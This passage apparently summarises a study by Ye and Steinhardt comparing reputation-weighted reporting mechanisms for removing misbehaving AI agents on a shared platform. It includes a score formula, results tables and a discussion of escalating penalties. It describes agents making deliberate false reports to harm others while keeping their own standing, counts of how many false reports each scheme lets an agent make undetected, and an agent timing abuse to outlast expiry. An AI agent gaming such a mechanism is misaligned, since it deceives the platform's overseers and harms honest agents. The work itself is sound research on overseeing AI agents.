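A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused, and the platform runs a check once that total reaches 2/3. One newcomer's report is therefore enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a score of 0.25 must report the same target three times unless others report that target too.

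An agent can protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. Counting each false report three times makes this harder but still not impossible. EscRepVote therefore counts the first false report as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on:

R = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

The table follows an agent that makes one false report for every true one.

| True and false reports, each | Every false report counts 1 | Every false report counts 3 | Rising count |
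|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

If each false report counts a fixed amount, true and false reports add to the formula in constant proportion, so the score levels off. The score falls towards zero if the count rises, because false reports then add more and more to the denominator. An agent that wants to keep its initial score over 100 reports can make 33 false ones if each counts 1, 14 if each counts 3, and 5 under the rising count.

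### How well the five mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each mechanism removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Worst of 12 settings | Best of 12 settings | Settings where it ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
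| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

Backfire had the highest score in five settings, all with prompts that encouraged agents to abuse reports. Under Backfire, agents that make many false reports soon get themselves removed. But it treats an honest mistake, or an error by the checker, like a deliberate lie. With the badly trained chatbots, it had the worst result of any mechanism in any setting. An operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect would be safer with EscRepVote, which also used less computation for checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

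It is less clear how much of this success came from escalation. EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 settings, but it both counts false reports more heavily from the start and raises the count each time. Ye and Steinhardt did not run a version with a fixed count of 3, but they did run one in which the count rises from 1, which isolates escalation better. That version scored higher than RepVote in 6 of 9 settings and lower in 3. The test used four runs per setting instead of eight, and the results varied a lot between runs.

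The experiment also provides no evidence about graduated penalties for breaking the norms themselves. Removal was the only sanction for doing so, and the platform imposed it at the first confirmed violation. Only the loss of influence for false reports escalated. Ye and Steinhardt leave milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or limits on how often an agent may act, to future work. They also suggest requiring agents to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, which would make it harder for them to free-ride on others' reports.

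A rising count can eventually silence honest reporters too. If the checker rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, its score is still 0.68 after 100 reports but only 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds. On a permanent platform, the operator would have to let old mistakes expire, as it must with old violations on a sanction ladder. A dishonest agent could then wait for its false reports to expire too.
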